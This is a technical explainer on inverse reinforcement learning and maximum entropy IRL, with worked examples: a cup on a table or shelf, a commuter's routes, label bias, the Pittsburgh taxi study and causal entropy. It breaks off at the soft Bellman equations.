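# Inferring a person's reward from joint demonstrations with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

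## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why does behaviour not settle the reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of using someone's behaviour to work out what they want. A program receives a record of behaviour, such as the routes a driver takes, and returns a reward function, which gives each situation a number for how good it is. The problem is called inverse because in reinforcement learning a program starts with the reward function and learns behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

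Engineers want to use IRL because rewards are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng say that they can drive but could not confidently write down the weights. Copying a driver's exact path would not work because the traffic differs on every trip, whereas a reward may carry over to new traffic. IRL is now used at large scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and of the economics literature on the same problem, describe a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, that improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

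Maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt IRL), which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is a common baseline in this field. They designed it to address a difficulty that every IRL method faces. Many different rewards explain the same behaviour equally well, even in very small problems.

### A cup, a table and a shelf

A person's sequence of choices is usually modelled with a Markov decision process. Suppose a person keeps a cup on either a table or a shelf. These are the two *states*. In each state the person has two *actions*, carrying the cup to the other place or leaving it. The *transition model* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The cup is awkward to lift, so carrying it succeeds with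 probability 0.6 and otherwise the cup stays where it was. If the person leaves the cup, it always stays in place. The *reward* is 1 for each time step with the cup on the shelf and 0 for each step with it on the table. The *discount factor*, γ, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half and a reward two steps away for a quarter.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Take the policy "carry the cup if it is on the table, leave it if it is on the shelf". The *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the person can expect from that state onwards. From the shelf it is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which comes to 2. From the table it is

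V = 0 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × V),

since the cup reaches the shelf with probability 0.6 and otherwise the person is back where they started. The solution is V = 0.75. The same pattern, reward now plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, holds in every Markov decision process; for the best policy it is called the Bellman equation.

A *Q-value* is the value of taking one particular action first and following the policy afterwards.

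| Cup is on | Q-value of carrying | Q-value of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Shelf | 1.625 | 2 |

In both rows the policy already picks the action with the higher Q-value, so no other policy earns more. It is optimal.

### Running the problem backwards

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer knows the states, the actions, the transition model and the discount factor, but not the reward. The observer sees the person carry the cup to the shelf and leave it there. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the general problem of finding the reward function behind observed, optimal behaviour. They called the main obstacle degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal.

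For the cup, we can work out the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour. Let x be the reward for a step on the table and y the reward for a step on the shelf. Under the observed policy, the shelf is worth 2y and the table 1.25x + 0.75y. Carrying the cup from the table is optimal exactly when the shelf is worth at least as much as the table, which simplifies to y ≥ x. Leaving the cup on the shelf gives the same condition. The true rewards, x = 0 and y = 1, therefore fit what the observer saw, but so do 0 and 100, −5 and −4, and 0 and 0.

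The pair of zeros is the embarrassing one. If every state has a reward of zero then every policy earns zero, no policy beats any other, and any behaviour at all is optimal. The same thing happens in every Markov decision process. Ng and Russell derived an exact test for whether a reward r fits an observed policy π, which Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, restate and extend to two agents. In the one-person case it reads, for every alternative action b,

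(P_π − P_b)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0.

Here P_π holds the next-state probabilities under the observed policy, P_b holds those for always taking action b, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r is the list of state values, so a reward r passes the test if the observed actions lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. A reward of zero in every state passes because it makes the left side zero.

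This ambiguity matters when conditions change. Suppose that each attempt to lift the cup now reduces the person's reward by 2. A person with rewards of 0 and 1 would leave the cup on the table, while a person with rewards of 0 and 100 would still carry it. The observer cannot tell from the earlier behaviour which of these rewards a person has.

Ng and Russell addressed this by adding preferences for choosing among rewards. They favoured the reward that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also added an adjustable penalty that pushes the reward to zero in all but a few states. These preferences are sensible ways to break ties, but they add no information about the person. If the cup's rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the margin rule alone gives −1 for the table and 1 for the shelf, when the true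 rewards were 0 and 1. A heavy enough penalty brings back the solution in which both rewards are zero.

### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng set a more modest goal than recovering the reward. The learner (the robot or program that does the inferring) only had to do as well as the demonstrator (the person whose behaviour it observes), as measured by the demonstrator's own unknown reward.

Their argument needs one assumption, that the reward is linear in known features. A feature is a measured property of a state, such as whether the car is in the middle lane. Each feature φ has a weight θ, and the reward of a state is the weighted sum

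R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s).

The cup has two features, "on the table" and "on the shelf", with weights θ = (x, y). A policy's feature counts, μ(π), are the discounted sums of each feature along a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in one episode), averaged over many trajectories. Because the reward is linear in the features, the policy's value is θ · μ(π), the sum of each count times its weight. Someone who starts with the cup on the table and follows the optimal policy has counts of 1.25 for the table and 0.75 for the shelf, so the value is 1.25x + 0.75y. To predict the policy's reward, an observer needs to know only those two counts about it.

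The guarantee follows in one line. If the learner's counts lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's counts μ_E, then

|θ · μ(π) − θ · μ_E| ≤ ‖θ‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε,

provided that the sizes of the weights add up to no more than 1. Suppose the learner's policy has counts of 1.30 and 0.70. The distance from 1.25 and 0.75 is about 0.07, so the learner earns within 0.07 of what the demonstrator earns, whichever permitted weights happen to be the true ones. It never has to find out which.

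To reach such a policy, Abbeel and Ng start from an arbitrary one. In each round, their algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin falls below ε. The weights serve only to generate policies, and Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm need not find the correct reward.

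The guarantee depends on two conditions. First, the learner needs enough trajectories to estimate the demonstrator's counts. For the cup, with an error of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, Abbeel and Ng prove that about 7,000 are sufficient, but this is a worst-case bound and far fewer may do in practice. Second, and more seriously, the reward must be linear in the chosen features. If the person also cares that the cup stands upright and no feature records this, a learner can match both counts perfectly and leave the cup upside down every time. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss grows in proportion to the part of the reward that the features miss, so the guarantee is useful only when that part is small.

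Even with the right features, different policies can match the same counts. Suppose the demonstrator is less consistent than before, and the observed counts are 1.5 for the table and 0.5 for the shelf. A learner can match these counts by choosing at random, at the start of each episode, either to follow the optimal policy throughout, with probability 2/3, or never to touch the cup, with probability 1/3. Another learner can match them by carrying the cup with probability 5/9 at each step while it is on the table, then leaving it once it is on the shelf. The first learner ignores the cup for whole episodes, while the second always gets it to the shelf eventually, but both earn the same reward under any weights on the two features.

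The same counts are also hard to explain as optimal behaviour. Someone who strictly preferred the shelf would carry the cup at every opportunity, and someone who strictly preferred the table would never carry it. Carrying it only some of the time is optimal only if x = y, meaning the person has no preference. Real demonstrations are rarely perfect, so Ziebart and colleagues designed MaxEnt IRL to handle this situation. Among all the distributions over trajectories that match the counts, it selects the most random one.

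### When the learner is in the room

So far the person has acted alone while someone watched. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as the classical assumption of IRL, in which the person acts optimally in isolation, as if no robot existed. A robot that works alongside people breaks this assumption in two distinct ways.

The simpler departure from the standard setting is that the learner's own actions also affect what happens. Kleine Büning and colleagues use a maze in which the person walks towards a target and the learner unlocks doors without knowing where the target is. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example. The transition model now depends on both parties' actions, so the record of an episode lists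 the state, the learner's action, the person's action, the next state, and so on. A *joint demonstration* is a trajectory that the demonstrator and a partner, either the learner or someone else, produce together in this way.

Suppose the shelf has a door that only a robot can open, and the robot opens it at random on half of the steps. The person still faces an ordinary Markov decision process, but a carry now succeeds with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6. Although the person's reward and policy are unchanged, the discounted count for the shelf falls from 0.75 to about 0.46.

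The other break is that the person's policy changes in response to the learner. If the robot never opens the door, anyone who finds lifting even slightly tiring will stop trying. Kleine Büning and colleagues model this as a game in which the learner commits to a policy at the start of each episode, and the person sees it and replies with their own. The reply is a *best response* if it earns the person the most reward possible given the learner's policy. In effect, the learner chooses the environment in which the person acts, and the demonstrations vary with that choice while the reward stays fixed. A person might also adapt to teach the robot, accepting less reward now so that it can infer what they want more accurately later.

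In both the cup and maze examples, the learner is meant to serve the person's reward. Mao and colleagues also allow the two parties to have separate aims, like a car and a pedestrian at the same junction.

### Regret

Since many rewards fit the same behaviour, the distance between the learned weights and the true ones is a poor measure of success. A more useful measure is *regret*, the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute it by finding the best policy for each reward and scoring both policies by the true reward.

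Suppose a robot takes over with the cup on the table, and the true rewards are 0 for the table and 1 for the shelf. If the robot has learned −1 and 1, the weights are wrong, but it still carries the cup to the shelf and its regret is zero. If it has learned 1 and 0, it leaves the cup on the table and its regret is the full 0.75. If it has learned zeros, every policy has the same learned value, and its regret can be anywhere from 0 to 0.75 depending on how it breaks the tie.

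The choice of measure matters in experiments too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues scored simulated robots by regret, by the distance between the learned and true rewards, and by the difference between the behaviour predicted from each. The three scores agreed only loosely, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.47 (a measure of consistency, where 1 is perfect agreement). In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use a measure similar to regret, summed over time. They class it as the weakest of their measures because a learned reward only has to identify the right action to score well. A learned reward can therefore have low regret in one setting and fail in another.

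When the person responds to the learner, Kleine Büning and colleagues compare the learner with the best policy it could have committed to, given how that person responds. For the shelf with a door, the robot's best policy is to keep the door open, which yields 0.75. Opening it half the time yields about 0.46, a regret of 0.29 per episode. If the person is clumsy or makes poor choices, the benchmark drops too, so regret counts only the extra reward the learner could have won with a better policy.

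## How does maximum entropy turn demonstrations into a reward?

To choose among the many distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's feature counts, Ziebart and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes put forward in 1957. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H = −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ),

where τ is a trajectory and the sum runs over all possible trajectories. Entropy is zero if one trajectory is certain, and highest if all of them are equally probable. The principle is to pick the distribution with the most entropy among those that fit the data. Any other choice would favour some trajectories over others without support from the feature counts.

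The mathematics is simplest in a deterministic world, where each action leads to one known next state, so the person's choices alone determine the trajectory. Road networks are nearly deterministic, and Ziebart and colleagues developed the method with driving in mind. Random outcomes require changes to the method.

### Three routes to work

Suppose a commuter drives from home (A) to an office (B). She can take a local road all the way, or take the highway to a junction (M) and then either finish on another local road or stay on the highway. The three routes contain 0, 1 and 2 highway segments, and this count is the only feature. Over eight trips, she takes the local route once, the mixed route twice and the highway route five times, so she averages (0 + 2 + 10) / 8 = 1.5 highway segments per trip.

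Here are three distributions over the routes that all have this average:

| Distribution | Local (0) | Mixed (1) | Highway (2) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never the local route | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Never the mixed route | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 | 0.90 |

The top two rows each give a route zero probability, which an average of 1.5 does not justify. The bottom row gives all three routes some probability and makes the highway just likely enough to reach the average.

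Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention another justification, based on a game against an adversary. Before each trip, a predictor assigns probabilities to the commuter's possible routes, then receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the route she takes. The adversary chooses her true habits, which must average 1.5 highway segments. A predictor who uses the top row receives an infinite penalty the first time she takes the local route, and one who uses the middle row receives an infinite penalty the first time she takes the mixed route. With the maximum entropy row, the average penalty is 0.90 whatever her habits are. Every other prediction has a higher worst-case average, because the adversary could choose the maximum entropy distribution as her true habits, and the average penalty would then exceed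 0.90.

### From entropy to reward weights

Write f(τ) for the feature counts of a trajectory and f̃ for their average over the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise the entropy H subject to two constraints:

Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1.

The standard tool for this is the Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective, multiplied by an adjustable number called a Lagrange multiplier. With multipliers θ (one for each feature) and η, it is

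Λ = −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ) + θ · (Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̃) + η (Σ P(τ) − 1).

At the maximum, a small change to the probability of any one trajectory makes no difference to Λ, so the derivative with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

−ln P(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + η = 0.

Rearranging gives P(τ) = exp(η − 1) × exp(θ · f(τ)). The first factor is the same for every trajectory, and its only role is to make the probabilities add up to 1. The result is

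P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(τ)).

The total Z is called the partition function. Trajectories that the transition model makes impossible have probability zero and do not count towards Z.

The multipliers θ enforce the constraint, but θ · f(τ) also has the form of a linear reward summed along a trajectory, so MaxEnt IRL treats θ as reward weights. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e (about 2.72). A trajectory with low reward is unlikely but still possible, so the model can account for occasional mistakes in a demonstration.

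For the commuter there is one weight, and we can find it by hand. Let x = exp(θ), so that the three routes have weights of 1, x and x². Their average number of highway segments must be 1.5:

(x + 2x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 1.5.

This simplifies to x² − x − 3 = 0, whose positive solution is x ≈ 2.303. The reward weight is θ = ln x ≈ 0.83, and Z = 1 + 2.303 + 5.303 ≈ 8.606. Dividing each route's weight by Z gives probabilities of about 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62, which are shown in the bottom row of the table. According to the fitted model, the commuter likes highways, and each additional highway segment makes a route 2.3 times as probable. The reward weight would have been zero if she had averaged exactly 1 segment, and negative if she had averaged fewer.

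### Fitting the weights

Solving an equation by hand is hopeless for a city's road network with dozens of features. Ziebart and colleagues instead use the fact that the same weights also maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations, meaning the probability that the model gives to the trajectories the person actually produced. Taking logarithms and averaging over the demonstrations gives

L(θ) = θ · f̃ − ln Z(θ).

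To climb towards the maximum, a learner needs the gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest. The derivative of θ · f̃ is f̃. The derivative of ln Z is Σ f(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z, which is the average feature count under the model's own probabilities. So the gradient is

∇L = f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. If the person used the highway more than the model predicts, the highway weight goes up. If she used it less, the weight comes down.

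Start with θ = 0. The commuter's three routes are then equally probable and the expected count is 1. She averaged 1.5, so the gradient is 0.5. If each step adds the full gradient to the weight, the fit proceeds like this:

| Weight θ | Expected highway segments | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 1.32 | 0.18 |
| 0.68 | 1.42 | 0.08 |
| 0.76 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| … | … | … |
| 0.83 | 1.50 | 0 |

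The average log-likelihood rises from −1.10 to −0.90, and this final value is the negative of the maximum entropy. Maximising entropy under the constraints and maximising likelihood over the weights are dual problems, so they lead to the same distribution.

In a deterministic world, gradient ascent on L cannot get stuck at a second-best solution, because the second derivative of L is minus the variance of the feature counts, which is never positive. At the maximum, the expected feature counts equal the observed ones. The model's stochastic policy therefore earns as much on average as the demonstrator did under any linear reward on those features, which is the guarantee Abbeel and Ng wanted.

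The gradient depends on the demonstrations only through their average counts. A second commuter who splits her trips evenly between the mixed route and the highway route also averages 1.5 highway segments, so she gets the same weight of 0.83. The model therefore gives the local route a probability of 0.12, no matter how many trips she makes without taking it. Telling the two commuters apart requires another feature, such as whether a trip uses the highway at all.

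Very consistent behaviour causes a different problem. If a commuter takes the highway route every time, her average count is 2, and no finite weight makes the expected count that high, so θ grows without limit during fitting. Modellers usually prevent this by penalising large weights. Ziebart and colleagues use exponentiated gradient descent, which has a similar restraining effect. They also note that the error bounds for estimating feature counts from a limited sample grow only with the logarithm of the number of features, so a learner can include many features.

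*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that the reward in this derivation is linear because its weights are the multipliers of the feature-matching constraint. Gleave and Toyer explain that the likelihood can also be used with nonlinear rewards, so any reward function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, can replace θ · f(τ). The gradient then compares how the reward changes with its parameters along the demonstrated trajectories and along the model's own. The guarantee of matched feature counts does not apply to such rewards.

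Researchers still build on these formulas. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the likelihood but replaces the weighted sum with a distance between a state's features and the parameters. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) applies the original linear form to demonstrations from several people with different preferences. One test mixed 20 unlabelled trajectories from two simulated walkers, one who preferred grass and one who preferred rocks. The algorithm estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each walker, and uses it to set how much the trajectory counts towards that walker's gradient.

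### Avoiding a list of every route

Each step of the climb needs the expected feature counts, which are sums over every possible trajectory. There can be too many trajectories to list. For example, a road with 20 junctions in a row, and two ways to get from each one to the next, has more than a million routes but only 40 road segments. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every route by working through the map twice, first backwards from the destination and then forwards from the start.

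For each place, the backward pass computes the total weight of all routes from there to the destination. With the fitted reward weight, each highway segment on the commuter's map multiplies a route's weight by 2.303, and each local road multiplies it by 1.

1. At the office, B, the trip is over, so the total is 1.
2. From the junction, M, the local road contributes 1 × 1 and the highway 2.303 × 1, for a total of 3.303.
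3. From home, A, the local road contributes 1 × 1. The highway leads to M and contributes 2.303 × 3.303 = 7.606. The total is 8.606.

The total at A is the partition function Z, computed without listing any complete route. The same totals give the probability of each choice. At A the commuter takes the highway with probability 7.606 / 8.606 ≈ 0.884, and at M she stays on it with probability 2.303 / 3.303 ≈ 0.697.

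The forward pass uses these choices to compute how often she reaches each place. She starts at A with probability 1 and reaches M with probability 0.884. From M she continues along the highway with probability 0.697, so she drives the second highway segment on 0.884 × 0.697 ≈ 0.616 of her trips. Her expected number of highway segments is 0.884 + 0.616 = 1.5, as it should be. On the road with 20 junctions, each pass would handle 40 segments rather than a million routes.

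The two passes are exact on the commuter's map, which has no loops and one fixed destination. For general problems, the 2008 algorithm is approximate. It runs the backward pass for a large, fixed number of steps, then uses the same choice probabilities at every step of the forward pass, regardless of how many steps remain.

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell et al., 2020) showed that the resulting feature counts can be wrong. Its proof uses an extreme case in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The 2008 algorithm then calculates that the person visits all states equally often, whatever the reward. But trajectories through high-reward states should be more probable under the path distribution that the algorithm is supposed to fit. A revised version from 2010 has the same error. Whether that path distribution is appropriate when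 outcomes are random is a separate question.

The replacement by Snoswell and colleagues keeps two totals for each state at each time step, one covering all the partial routes that reach the state in that many steps and the other covering all the ways of continuing from it. Multiplying the two and dividing by Z gives the exact probability of being in that state at that time. Because demonstrations may have different lengths, Snoswell and colleagues also pad the shorter ones with steps in a dummy state that doesn't affect the reward. The padding makes the running time grow in proportion to the length of the longest demonstration rather than its square, and it made the program about 100 times faster on their larger test grid.

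FrozenLake is a standard test problem in which a walker crosses a slippery grid of 16 cells. After 50 demonstrations on it, the average regret, summed over all starting cells, was 55 with the exact algorithm, 634 with the 2008 algorithm and 597 with the 2010 version.

### Label bias

MaxEnt IRL assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. Several earlier methods assigned them to one action at a time, with the formula

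P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a)),

where Q* is the action's Q-value under the optimal policy. This looks like nearly the same idea, but it can give quite different predictions.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths from A to B. Paths 1 and 2 share their first stretch and divide later, while path 3 is separate from the start. The action-based model gives each of the two actions available at A a probability of 50 per cent, because they are equally good. Path 3 therefore gets 50 per cent, and paths 1 and 2 get 25 per cent each. MaxEnt IRL gives each path one third.

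The commuter's map has the same shape, and the backward pass shows why the models differ. With θ = 0, all three routes are equally good. The total at M is 2, because two routes lead on from there, and the total at A is 3. The commuter therefore takes the road to M with probability 2/3, and each route has probability 1/3. The action-based model values the road to M only by the best route beyond it, so a second good route doesn't raise that road's value.

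This effect is called label bias, a name from research on labelling the words in a text. Paths through parts of the map with many branches get too little probability, and paths with few branches get too much, so the best path can be less probable than a worse one. Suppose paths 1, 2 and 3 have rewards of 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The action-based model gives path 3, the worst, a probability of 43 per cent and path 1 only 30 per cent, while MaxEnt IRL gives path 1 38 per cent and path 3 28 per cent. The action-based model's probabilities also depend on the direction of travel. On the way home from B, all three of the commuter's roads are available at once, so with equal rewards the model instead gives each road a probability of one third.

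MaxEnt IRL's predictions also depend on how finely the modeller divides the map and which paths count as distinct, because equally good paths get equal probability. If the modeller adds a service road that runs alongside path 3, there are four equally good paths instead of three, and the predicted share of trips that set off in that direction rises from a third to a half, even though a real driver would hardly notice the difference.

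### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. GPS devices recorded more than 3,000 hours and 100,000 miles of their driving over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as the states, and 900,000 possible moves between them. The researchers divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the rest to fit the weights and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

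The learner took no part in any trip, so the drivers were not responding to it, and the results do not show how well the method works with people who adapt to the learner.

Each route had 22 feature counts. Most were miles driven on roads of a particular type, speed or number of lanes, and the rest were counts of each kind of turn, such as hard lefts. The researchers assumed that every driver shared the same weights, whatever the destination. To save computing time, they spread the probability over a fixed set of reasonably good paths instead of all possible ones. The fitted weights can be converted into penalties in seconds. Each additional road segment, for example, carried a penalty equivalent to 1.4 seconds, which counts against routes made up of many short streets.

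For each test trip, the models had the start and the destination and had to predict the route. MaxEnt IRL had four rivals:

- The time-based model picks the fastest route, using the speed of each road.
- Max margin planning looks for weights that make the demonstrated routes better than the alternatives by a clear margin.
- The action-based model, the one that suffers from label bias, predicts its most probable path.
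- The version marked "costs" takes the weights fitted by the action-based model but predicts the cheapest path.

| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |
| Action-based (costs) | 77.74% | 50.75% | n/a |
| Action-based | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Max margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | n/a |
| Time-based | 72.38% | 43.12% | n/a |

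MaxEnt IRL performed best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements were statistically significant, but the margins are small. It matched 1.05 percentage points more of the distance than the next-best model, or about a tenth of a mile on a ten-mile trip. It also matched at least 90 per cent of the route on about 165 more of the 7,403 trips. Even the time-based model, which learns nothing about drivers' preferences, is only 6.4 points behind in distance matched.

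Label bias seems to have done little harm to the route predictions. Choosing the highest-reward path avoids the bias at the prediction stage, but improved the action-based model by less than half a point. The gap in log probability is more impressive. If these are natural logarithms, MaxEnt IRL gave the routes drivers took almost three times as much probability as the action-based model did, on a geometric average. This matters for any application that requires the probability of a route and not only the most likely route.

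One such application is predicting where a driver is going. Bayes' theorem gives each possible destination a score based on the total weight of the routes to it from the driver's current position, relative to the total weight of the routes to it from the start. The backward pass already computes these totals. If the driver has been heading west, eastern destinations become improbable because reaching them would now require a detour.

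Better features seem to have helped more than the choice of method. A follow-up, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (2009), added information about the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion, and the match rose to 82.6 per cent of route distance, against 72.5 per cent for travel time alone. The same paper includes a preliminary test outside driving, on diaries of daily activities from 12,248 Americans. MaxEnt IRL again did slightly better, needing an average of 118.3 bits to encode a person's day, compared with 122.6 for a simple model that predicts each activity from the one before.

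The 2008 algorithm did much worse in a later test on taxis. Snoswell and colleagues used GPS records from Porto, Portugal, on a network of 292,604 road segments. They fitted the models to 13,551 trips and tested them on 5,808 others. Their exact algorithm matched a median of 64.3 per cent of the route distance. Choosing the shortest path matched 50.5 per cent, the 2008 algorithm 31.4 per cent and a model with random weights 27.1 per cent.

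The 2008 algorithm did barely better than random weights. The median gap between the features of its predicted routes and those of the real ones was 178 km, although the longest trip in the data was 29 km, so its predictions must have included very long detours. In Pittsburgh, the restriction to reasonably good paths would have excluded such routes, which may be why the approximation did not visibly hurt the results there. The two studies also used different features and different cities, so the drop from 78.79 to 31.4 per cent does not measure the error in the algorithm. The comparison within Porto is fairer. There, the exact calculation beat the shortest path by 14 points, while the 2008 algorithm lost to it by 19.

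## What changes when chance or a partner intervenes between decisions?

A driver who turns onto the highway ends up on the highway, so a recorded route reflects little besides the driver's choices. When someone lifts an awkward cup or crosses an icy car park, chance also affects where each action leads. A learner that confuses the effects of chance with the person's choices will infer the wrong reward.

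### Choosing after the dice have fallen

In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues handled random transitions by imagining that chance rolls all its dice before the episode begins. One set of rolls fixes the next state for every action the person could take. Given those rolls the world is deterministic, so the formula for deterministic worlds applies, with a partition function Z that depends on the rolls. The exact distribution averages over all possible rolls, which is generally intractable. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for all rolls. This leaves

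P(τ) ≈ exp(θ · f(τ)) × Π P(s′ | s, a) / Z(θ),

where the product Π runs over the transitions in the trajectory.

The problem appears even in a single choice. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A gamble gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal chance, so its expected reward is also 1. The safe action has a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.72, and the gamble has a weight of 0.5 × e⁰ + 0.5 × e² ≈ 4.19. The formula gives the gamble a probability of 4.19 / 6.91 ≈ 0.61, although the expected rewards are equal.

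Both steps of the derivation are wrong. The first lets the person see the dice before she chooses. She takes the gamble with probability 0.73 if it is going to win and 0.27 if it is going to lose. These average to 0.5, but she could behave this way only if she knew the outcome in advance. The second step makes winning dice more likely. Z is 10.1 when the gamble is going to win and 3.7 when it is going to lose, and dividing each case by its own Z keeps the two equally likely. With a single Z for both, the probability of winning dice rises from 0.5 to 0.73, the probability that she gambles becomes 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27 ≈ 0.61, and she wins 88 per cent of her gambles.

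Gleave and Toyer explain the same flaw as a "log cost". Moving the transition probabilities inside the exponential subtracts −ln P from the reward for each transition of probability P. Winning the gamble therefore loses ln 2 ≈ 0.69 of the prize of 2, leaving 1.31, which is still more than the reward for the safe action. A large enough prize can outweigh any such penalty. If all the rewards are five times larger, the formula gives the gamble a probability of 0.99. But no real policy can make a trajectory containing a chance event of probability ε more probable than ε.

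Bad outcomes barely affect the weight the formula gives a route. In Gleave and Toyer's example, one route always reaches a goal worth 1, while a shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise earns −100. Since exp(−100) is practically zero, the −100 outcome leaves the shortcut's weight almost unchanged. If the goal gives its reward only once, on arrival, the formula favours the shortcut for any discount factor below about 0.31, even though the shortcut's expected reward is about −50.

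### Luck mistaken for preference

Now suppose that a learner observes someone who is indifferent and takes the gamble half the time. The learner is given the gamble's rewards, 0 and 2, and must infer the reward of the safe action. The 2008 formula gives each action a probability of 0.5 only if the safe action also has a weight of 4.19, so the learner infers a reward of ln 4.19 ≈ 1.43 when the true reward is 1. The person appears to dislike risk. If the learner later has to choose for her between this safe action and another with a certain reward of 1.3, it will pick the first, which is worse.

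If the learner has to infer how much she cares about money, the weight inferred with the 2008 formula depends on her luck. Suppose pay is the only feature and she makes 20 choices, ten of them gambles. If she wins five gambles, she averages 1 per choice, and an exact fit of the formula gives pay a weight of 0. If she wins seven, the average is 1.2 and the weight is 0.41. If she wins three, the average is 0.8 and the weight is −0.41, as though she preferred less money. Her choices are the same in all three cases, and they contain no information about how much she values pay, because both actions pay the same on average.

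*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces the heuristic derivation of the 2008 formula with a more rigorous one. It shows that, among all distributions that match the feature counts, the formula gives the one closest to the world's own dynamics, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average gap between the log probabilities that two distributions assign). But the problem remains, because the closest distribution may still match the counts by shifting the odds of chance events.

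The 2008 formula is still in use. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) includes random transitions in the trajectory distribution. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) assumes a demonstrator who maximises reward plus the randomness of their actions, then uses the 2008 formula for the trajectory probabilities. That assumption and the formula agree in general only when transitions are deterministic.

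### Causal entropy

The remedy is to change which randomness the method maximises. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, count only the randomness of the actions, and condition each action only on what the person has seen by then:

H(A ‖ S) = Σ H(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

The double bar distinguishes this *causal entropy* from ordinary conditional entropy, which conditions every action on all the states, including later ones. Suppose the person tosses a coin to decide whether to gamble. Her causal entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The conditional entropy of her action is zero, because her action can be inferred from the payment of 0, 1 or 2, even though she didn't know the payment when she chose.

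The entropy of whole trajectories has the opposite defect. Gleave and Toyer show that it equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. For the coin-tosser it is 1.04, of which 0.35 comes from the gamble's outcome. Maximising it with no other constraint would make her gamble two-thirds of the time, rather than the half that maximising causal entropy gives, because gambles have uncertain outcomes.

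### The soft Bellman equations

The optimisation problem is now to maximise causal entropy while matching the demonstrator's feature counts, given the transition model. As before, the Lagrange multipliers θ become reward weights. For fixed θ, the policy has to maximise

E[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − ln π(aₜ | sₜ))],

where r is the weighted sum of features. This is the expected reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

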